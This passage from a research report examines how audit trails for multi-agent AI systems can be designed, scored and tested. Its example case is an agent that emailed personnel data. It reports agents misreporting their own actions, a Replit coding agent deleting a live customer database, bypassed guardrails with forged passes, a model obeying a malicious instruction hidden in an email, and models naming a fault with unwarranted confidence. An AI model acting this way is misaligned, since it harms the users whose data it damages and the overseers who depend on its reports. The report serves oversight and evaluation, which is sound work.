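A plain fingerprint can still reveal short or predictable texts. Suppose a row contains only an employee's name and salary. Someone who knows the name could calculate the fingerprint for every plausible salary in less than a second and see which one matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed hashes for identifiers in the log and keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. A keyed hash includes a secret in the calculation, so someone without the secret can't test guesses.

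Commitments also help when a company has to erase data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand erasure in some circumstances, with exceptions such as when the law requires the company to keep the data. If a former employee's row is part of a log entry, deleting it changes the entry's fingerprint and breaks the chain. An auditor might then be unable to tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up.

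If the log contains only a commitment, the company can delete the row from the restricted store and leave the chain intact. It should use a different random secret for each row and delete that secret too, because anyone who held a single secret for the whole log could still test guesses about the deleted row. The company could also log who ordered the deletion and why.

This keeps the chain intact after the deletion, and the log still proves that a text existed. But nobody can tell whether the text contained personnel data, so a policy that depends on its contents can no longer be checked. A fingerprint may also still count as personal data if the company can link it to someone.

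Long-term memory makes deletion harder. Shah and Kathrotia want companies to keep any part of a conversation that has entered an agent's memory for as long as the memory exists, so that an auditor can find out where the memory came from. An employee's data could then stay in the log for years because an agent stored it in memory.

Audit records can also expose information about the people who use and supervise agents. A log of how long each manager spent on an approval could help explain the email disclosure, but an employer could use it to rank staff. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit trails shouldn't become an excuse to monitor workers, and recommend that companies log who reads the records.

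### Joining the records of several companies

Suppose the notification agent belongs to a supplier. The company's log records what was sent to the supplier, and the supplier's log records the two drafts and the email, so neither company can reconstruct the whole case alone. The supplier may not want to share its log because it could contain trade secrets or other customers' data. The two logs may also use different identifiers and field names, and their timestamps may come from unsynchronized clocks.

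A hash chain by itself fixes the order of events within one log, but not across both. The companies could establish part of the order between the logs by exchanging fingerprints at each handover. If the supplier's entry for the incoming task includes the latest fingerprint from the company's log, the supplier must have written that entry after the company wrote the entry with that fingerprint.

Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers for companies that won't share their full logs. A pointer gives a record's location and identifier, along with a few harmless details, such as the model version and the fingerprints of relevant files. In the email case, the company could publish the fingerprint of the attachment it handed over, and the supplier could publish the fingerprint of the attachment it sent. If the fingerprints match, the private rows were already in the file when the supplier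 received it. If they differ, the file changed at the supplier, but the auditor would need to see both versions to find out how.

Keyed hashes protect private data, but they make it harder to match records between companies. If each company uses its own secret key, the same attachment has a different hash in each company's records. To match them, the companies would have to share a key for each handover or give both keys to an auditor.

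Ojewale and colleagues also suggest that a neutral organisation could run one log for all the companies involved. This would settle the order of events and give auditors one place to look. The companies would have to agree on who runs the log and who pays for it, and the organisation might learn a lot about their business from the metadata alone.

*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a standard format for audit records. The draft, dated 26 August, defines a record for each agent session and an "Audit Package" that a company could give to a regulator. It extends an existing architecture, Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). A common package would save regulators from learning every supplier's format, but the draft is one author's proposal and companies are not obliged to follow it.

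Nian and colleagues list two parts of the problem as open research questions. One is how to record a full chain of responsibility without requiring every agent framework to use the same event format. The other is how several companies, each with a partial and separately protected trace, could reach a joint verdict if none of them holds the complete record.

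## How could a unified audit trail be assessed?

An audit trail works if investigators can reach correct verdicts from it. A company can assess this indirectly by measuring how much of a run the trail records. Nian and colleagues define metrics for a trail's contents. The company can also test the trail directly by giving it to investigators, then checking their answers against what it already knows happened in the run. Researchers have tried most parts of this direct test separately, usually with language models as the investigators.

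### Seven measures of a record

The metrics start from a list of policy-relevant actions, which each company has to draw up itself.

| Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Relevant actions with at least one recorded field / all relevant actions |
| Record fidelity | Recorded fields / required fields for each logged action, averaged over those actions |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | Phases that the record identifies / phases that occurred |
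| Gap burden | Total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time |
| Structural policy decidability rate | Policies that the record can decide / all policies |
| Attribution completeness | Relevant actions with a full responsibility chain / all relevant actions |
| Integrity strength | Level 0 (no protection) to level 3 (signed) |

Some faults show up in only one metric. A log that records only that each tool ran would have an action coverage of 1 and a record fidelity close to 0. A log that identifies nine of ten phases has a lifecycle coverage of 0.9 whether the missing phase lasted one step or 1,000, but the gap burden would be very different in the two cases.

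A run counts as auditable if its gap burden stays within the company's limit and the other six scores reach the company's minimums.

Most of these metrics compare the log with what happened, including actions the log missed. In ordinary operation, the company may have no other record of those actions, so it can calculate these metrics reliably only for test runs or for actions that leave evidence elsewhere, such as emails on a mail server.

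### Scoring the email case

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the company lists ten relevant actions, which fall into five phases.

| Action | Phase | Logged? | Full chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The employee gives the orchestrator the task | Retrieval | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The orchestrator delegates the retrieval | Retrieval | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The database agent runs the query | Retrieval | Yes | No |
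| 4. The orchestrator saves the result as a file | Retrieval | Yes | Yes |
| 5. The orchestrator delegates the delivery | First attempt | Yes | Yes |
| 6. The notification agent calls the email tool with draft 1 | First attempt | Yes | No |
| 7. The guardrail blocks the call | Block | No | No |
| 8. The manager approves draft 2 | Approval | No | No |
| 9. The notification agent sends draft 2 | Delivery | Yes | No |
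| 10. The notification agent files a copy | Delivery | Yes | No |

Each entry should have five fields: who acted, the operation, its arguments, its result and the time. The log leaves out the results, so its eight entries contain 32 of the 40 required fields. It records which agent acted and who gave that agent its task, but no one earlier in the chain of delegation. That chain is therefore complete only for actions by the employee and the orchestrator.

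The company has four policies:

- The database agent may not use the email tool.
- Agents may send email only during working hours.
- An agent may email only the recipient named in the request it is working on.
- A manager must approve each email.

An auditor can use the log to check compliance with the policies on tools and working hours, but not with those on recipients and approvals. The log can't be used to check the recipient policy because it also covers other employees' requests and doesn't link each email to a request. It can't be used to check the approval policy because it doesn't record approvals. The log is append-only, which puts it at level 1 for integrity.

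The company then makes two improvements. It adds a delegation identifier to every logged event, and later it adds a hash chain.

| Metric | Original log | With delegation identifiers | With a hash chain too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | 8/10 = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Record fidelity | 32/40 = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lifecycle coverage | 3/5 = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gap burden | 2 steps | 2 steps | 2 steps |
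| Policy decidability | 2/4 = 0.5 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Attribution completeness | 4/10 = 0.4 | 8/10 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Integrity strength | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each identifier points back to the delegation it came from, as Mishra and Sharad recommend, so an auditor can trace every logged action to the employee. The identifiers also link each email to a request, so an auditor can determine whether the emails complied with the policy on recipients. Attribution can't rise above 0.8 because the block and the approval have no log entries, and the company therefore can't attach identifiers to them. The hash chain changes only the integrity level because it adds no information about the run.

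These improvements would do little to resolve the complaint, because the block, the approval and the 412 personnel rows would still be missing from the log. Recording the block and the approval would raise action and lifecycle coverage to 1. It would also make the last policy decidable if the entry included the approver's position.

### High scores from an unhelpful log

If the company stored the result of the query, an investigator could see that the database agent had fetched personnel rows. The result may be the most useful field in the case, but adding it would raise record fidelity only from 0.8 to 0.825 (33/40), because the metric gives every required field of an action the same weight.

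A company could also raise its scores without helping an investigator. It could log entries with only one field, since these still count towards action coverage. It could add four trivial policies, such as a rule that no agent may act before the system's launch date, which would lift the original log's policy decidability from 0.5 to 0.75 (6/8). It could also leave awkward actions off its list of relevant actions. If it listed none, it would score 1 for action coverage, record fidelity and attribution by convention.

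Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, makes the related criticism that the metrics measure how complete a record is, not whether the evidence supports a particular claim. A log could contain 99 per cent of a system's actions and still omit the one an investigator needs.

### A test with known answers

A direct test would avoid this problem by measuring what investigators can establish from the log. It could proceed as follows:

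1. Choose a fixed set of tasks and run each one several times, because agents may act differently each time.
2. Record what happens by a route that doesn't depend on the audit trail.
3. Repeat the tasks with deliberate faults.
4. Delete or alter entries in copies of the logs.
5. Give investigators the logs, the company's policies and a set of questions.
6. Score their answers for accuracy and time, and compare the results with those from a different log of the same runs.

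### Ground truth from outside the log

In the email case, a dummy mail server could keep every message and the database could keep its own list of queries. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, which rebuilds reported agent incidents offline. Their software inspects the final state of the test environment to decide whether harm occurred, because agents sometimes misreport their actions. One replication is based on a 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. There, the software checks whether the rows still exist.

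Wang and colleagues built 108 incident replications, at an average cost of $3.28 each, to test models and the causes named in incident reports. Each replication has a matched control that lacks only the suspected cause. In the Replit case, the control runs the agent's tests on a temporary database instead of the live one. Across all the replications, agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of incident runs, but in at most 1 per cent of control runs. A company could also use the replications as a workload for comparing audit trails.

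Ground truth needs to come from outside the system under test. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. Mishra and Sharad's simulation had no outside source of ground truth, so it could not have revealed a mistake by their gateway.

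Outside records also determine which claims an audit can confirm. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, one authenticated action and a complete list of an agent's permissions can be enough to prove that the agent exceeded them. To confirm that it never did, an auditor needs independent records that would have shown any violation.

### Deliberate faults

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that traces a multi-agent system and inserts faults at the same points. It can delay, drop or shorten messages between agents. It can also make tools time out, disappear or return malformed results, and cause similar failures in calls to the model. Developers run a task normally, run it again with a fault, and compare the two traces.

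So far, Seyedghorban and colleagues have validated the tool only with one-second delays. They ran 30 programming tasks five times under each condition. In a simple two-agent system, delaying one message by a second lengthened the run by about 1.3 seconds on average. In the larger ChatDev system, the average increase was 59 seconds and the median 6.6 seconds. Some of that increase may be ordinary variation between runs, since a delay shouldn't by itself change what the agents write. The experiment shows that the tool can insert a fault and measure its effect on running time, but not whether an investigator could find a dropped message from the trace.

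A test based on the email case would also need faults that this tool doesn't offer, such as an overly broad query, a missing approval or a guardrail that never ran. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) meet part of this need with AgentChaosBench. They inserted ten types of fault, including bypassed guardrails and tasks sent to the wrong agent, into five multi-agent systems. The benchmark has 250 faulty traces and 25 normal ones, all from real runs.

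They removed every marker of the inserted faults before anyone tried to diagnose them. A company using Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool would have to do the same, because the tool writes the type of fault into the affected span, where an investigator could simply read it.

### Damaged logs

Tamper detection is easy to test automatically. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) reports a test with edits at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A plain hash chain detected every edit except the one to the last event, and adding a Merkle tree detected all ten. Neither method can detect from a single copy that someone has split the log into two versions, because each version is valid by itself.

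In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a chain of keyed hashes detected all 500 attempts to tamper with a log. The test covered five methods, including changing, deleting and reordering entries. But every deletion was from the middle of the log, and the attacker never had the key. The result therefore doesn't show whether the chain would detect the removal of the last entries, or changes by a company that holds the key to its own records. A fuller test would include both cases, along with an action that the harness never logged.

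### Investigators and set questions

For the email case, the questions might be:

- Did the run break any of the company's policies?
- Which query supplied the data in the attachment?
- How many times did the agent try to send an email?
- Who approved the final version, and what had that person seen?
- On whose authority did the database agent read the personnel rows?

The test should let investigators answer "the log doesn't show this" and count that answer as correct when it is true. An investigator who guesses correctly from inadequate evidence might blame the wrong person next time.

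*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) is the closest experiment to this so far. Zhu and Pu generated 312 traces of simple workflows, 216 of which contained a fault. In each faulty run, one component chose the wrong record, and a later component updated it. They gave five language models several versions of each trace, with different fields removed, and asked them to determine whether the run had failed and at which step the mistake began.

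With the full trace, the models found the original step in 33.8 to 97.2 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Another version kept only a conservative selection of fields that fit OpenTelemetry's conventions. The models still detected failures almost perfectly from this version, but none found the original step in more than 0.5 per cent of cases. They nearly always chose the later step at which the wrong record changed. A similar log of the email case might show that an email disclosed private data but not that the query had fetched too much.

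The fields showing what each component had decided mattered most. Without them, every model's accuracy in finding the original step fell to zero. Four of the five models were at least as accurate when the tools' inputs, results and state changes were removed. Zhu and Pu suggest that extra detail about later events can draw a model away from the original step.

The study also tested whether models would report that the evidence was inadequate. It used pairs of traces that looked identical but contained faults with different origins, so the trace alone could not show which step was at fault. In the more detailed of these traces, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin in 12.5 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 87.5 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time. Asking the models to first rule out other explanations reduced these errors for the Claude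 and GPT models but not for the other two. A company that uses a language model to read its audit trail should therefore test the model on cases where the trace does not show which step was at fault.

On AgentChaosBench, the best model named the right type of fault in only 24.8 per cent of faulty runs. Bypassed guardrails were especially hard to identify. No model included this fault among its top three guesses in more than one of the 25 cases, and giving the models a normal run of the same task for comparison didn't help. A forged "pass" looks the same as a genuine one unless the investigator knows that the guardrail should have blocked the request, so investigators need the company's policies as well as the log.

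None of these experiments used human investigators, and Ojewale and colleagues call for studies of how auditors and regulators use audit trails in practice. A company could recruit people who hadn't built the system, assign each case at random to one of two log formats, and time their answers. The test would need a fair number of cases. Under the statistical method Wang and colleagues use for their replications, getting all 15 verdicts right would still be compatible with an error rate of about 20 per cent, and getting all 30 right with about 11 per cent.

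| Part of the test | Already tried | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks | Matched incident and control runs (Wang and colleagues) | Using them to compare audit trails |
| Independent ground truth | Checks of the environment's final state; logs kept outside the harness | Independent records of approvals and delegations |
| Deliberate faults | Delays (Seyedghorban and colleagues); ten types of fault in AgentChaosBench | Overly broad queries and missing approvals |
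| Damaged logs | Edited, deleted, reordered and forged entries | Giving damaged logs to investigators who don't know about the damage |
| Set questions | Language models (Zhu and Pu; AgentChaosBench) | Human investigators |
| Time | Counts of search operations (Mishra and Sharad) | Timed comparisons of two log formats |

### Before, during and after operation

The test above takes place after a run. Nian and colleagues argue that a company also needs to assess its agents before and during operation, because different information is available at each stage.

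| Stage | What the company could check in the email case | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Whether the email tool has logging and an approval step, and whether the database agent can read personnel rows | Whether the agents will produce complete entries in practice |
| During | Whether every message on the mail server has a matching log entry | Whether a later step will cause harm |
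| After | Whether an investigator can reconstruct the two attempts and the approval | Anything that left no trace in the surviving records |

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared automated methods at all three stages, using 1,187 agent configurations and 1,162 recorded runs. The task before a run was to find permissions that the agent didn't need. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed cases and false alarms. Flagging every permission scored 0.601, only slightly below simple rules at 0.654 and a language model at 0.695.

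The methods tried to predict failure during a run, using an incomplete trace. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best scored 0.818 on programming tasks and 0.645 on customer service tasks. With the finished traces, the best scores were 0.850 and 0.665. In a separate set of 126 failed runs, the best method found the faulty step in 45.2 per cent of the runs.

Zhao and colleagues point out that a low score at any stage could mean that the record contains too little or that the method is poor. A company could tell these apart by giving the same method a fuller record. If the method's accuracy rises, the original record was part of the problem.

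High scores can be misleading too. In one of the six sources of configurations, the permission an agent needed always came first in the list. A rule based only on this order therefore found all 510 unnecessary permissions without error. Anyone who tests an audit trail with deliberate faults should check whether an equally simple rule can find them.

Investigators may also find that the system has changed since the incident. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines the records of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. An investigator can often follow a user's request through the agent's recorded reasoning to its tool calls. But OpenClaw doesn't keep the exact text the model received at each step, and its memory and settings may have changed since the run. A company could find such gaps before an incident by asking someone to reconstruct an ordinary run from a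 month earlier.

### The scan of six open-source projects

To gather evidence about systems before deployment, Nian and colleagues used Agent Audit, which checks agents' code and configuration for security faults. An archived Agent Audit report lists 617 findings in six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The program classed 269 of the findings (44 per cent) as critical and put 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept text from a language model without checking it, which could let an attacker run commands or extract data.

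Nian and colleagues treat security as a prerequisite for auditability. For example, if agents don't authenticate one another, a log may attribute a message to the wrong agent. This is reasonable, but the scan didn't examine any logs, and a tool that accepts dangerous input could still record every call. The researchers describe the findings as indirect evidence and list predicting audit gaps from code as an open problem.

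The 617 findings are also unconfirmed, and a raw count like this can greatly overstate the number of flaws. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the program, which produced 680 findings and automatically classed 615 (90.4 per cent) as likely false positives. Most of these concerned privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions, so the share may be much lower in the other six projects.

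The paper's main evidence comes from Agent Audit, Aegis and the method for recovering authorship from text, all built by members of the same research group. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case. They have not yet carried out a complete audit, which would require a deployed system with known violations, a full set of records and someone to evaluate the verdict.

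### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish an Auditability Card, a short form with six questions about what their system records. The table gives the researchers' own answers for Aegis and invented answers for the email case after the company has added delegation identifiers and a hash chain.

| Question | Aegis | Email case (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| What policy-relevant actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with arguments, output, time and policy decision | Eight of ten actions, without their results |
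| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation chains | Retrieval, first attempt and delivery, but not blocks or approvals |
| Which policies can a program check? | Configurable rules, with each decision stored next to the call | Three of four |
| What responsibility chain is available? | The agent that acted and its session; only part of the chain before that | The full chain for every logged action |
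| What protects the record from changes? | Signatures and a hash chain (level 3) | A hash chain (level 2) |
| What happens when logs are missing or detached? | No built-in recovery; investigators depend on outside evidence | Only the mail server's and database's own logs remain |

The card would help a buyer notice that the system in the email case doesn't record approvals. Its main weakness is that developers fill it in themselves without having to measure anything. Nian and colleagues suggest that agent frameworks could generate part of the card from their settings. This would save work, but the settings show only what the system should record. The actual log could still be incomplete because of a failed connection or a full disk. Developers could make the card more reliable by adding measured scores and describing the test that produced them.

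### AgentAudit's trust score

AgentAudit is a separate project from the Agent Audit scanner, despite the similar name. Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, developed it through an internship programme at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and published it in September. It reads the trace of a finished task and gives the agent ten scores from 0 to 100. The Composite Trust Score is their weighted sum:

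CTS = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w₁₀S₁₀

| Modules | Weight of each |
|---|---|
| Instruction integrity; tool correctness | 0.15 |
| Planning; tool selection; tool invocation; alignment | 0.10 |
| Memory; tool faithfulness; security | 0.08 |
| Execution integrity | 0.06 |

AgentAudit caps an agent's total score at 30 if its score for security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity is 29.9 or lower. Without the cap, an agent that scored 90 on nine modules and 20 for security would have a weighted total of 84.4.

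Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average at 95.1, followed by GPT-5 at 80.6, Sarvam 105B at 57.6, Llama 3.3 70B at 45.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 22.6. Each model attempted each task only once, so one unusual run could have changed a model's average considerably. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the traces, including its own, which Nag and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

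The detailed results are another reason for caution, because a company that used only the total score could choose an agent that had followed an attacker's instruction. In a task with an attack hidden in an email, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 even though AgentAudit classified its behaviour as "unsafe compliance", meaning that the model had understood the malicious instruction and followed it. GPT-5 scored 30, and avoided the attack because it had failed to understand the task. AgentAudit also reported unsafe compliance by both models in a trip-planning task that contained no attack.

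AgentAudit currently evaluates single agents. It could score the database agent and the notification agent separately, but it has no module for delegation or messages between agents. If the orchestrator had asked for "statistics" when the employee asked for "departmental statistics", AgentAudit could not have directly checked that handover. It also needs the full trace and a hidden correct answer, so it can't be used for opaque agents or most live tasks.

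AgentAudit evaluates an agent's conduct but does not check the trace. If the trace omitted the blocked email, the score would be wrong and the report would not show the error. A company would therefore have to test the audit trail before relying on the score.

### Setting thresholds

Nian and colleagues give no figures for the minimum scores, but suggest that future work could derive them from expert judgement, regulation or benchmarks. Ojewale and colleagues propose "audit profiles" that would specify the minimum evidence for each sector. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to record inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and reasoning. It makes the operator of the orchestration layer responsible for keeping the trails of several agents coherent. A company would still have to turn such lists into minimum scores.

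A single threshold for all actions would be risky. If agents make 10,000 tool calls an hour, an action coverage of 0.99 leaves 100 calls an hour unrecorded, which could include every email to an outsider. The company could require full coverage for emails and payments and accept a lower score for searches of public documents.

To help set these levels, the company could remove fields from a log one at a time and test when investigators' accuracy falls below an acceptable level. Zhu and Pu's results suggest that this will depend more on which fields are missing than on how many. Under Nian and colleagues' definition, a higher score can never make a run less auditable, but in Zhu and Pu's experiment several models did better with less information. A company should therefore probably specify the fields that each kind of action requires, and use the percentages to check how consistently its log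 includes them.
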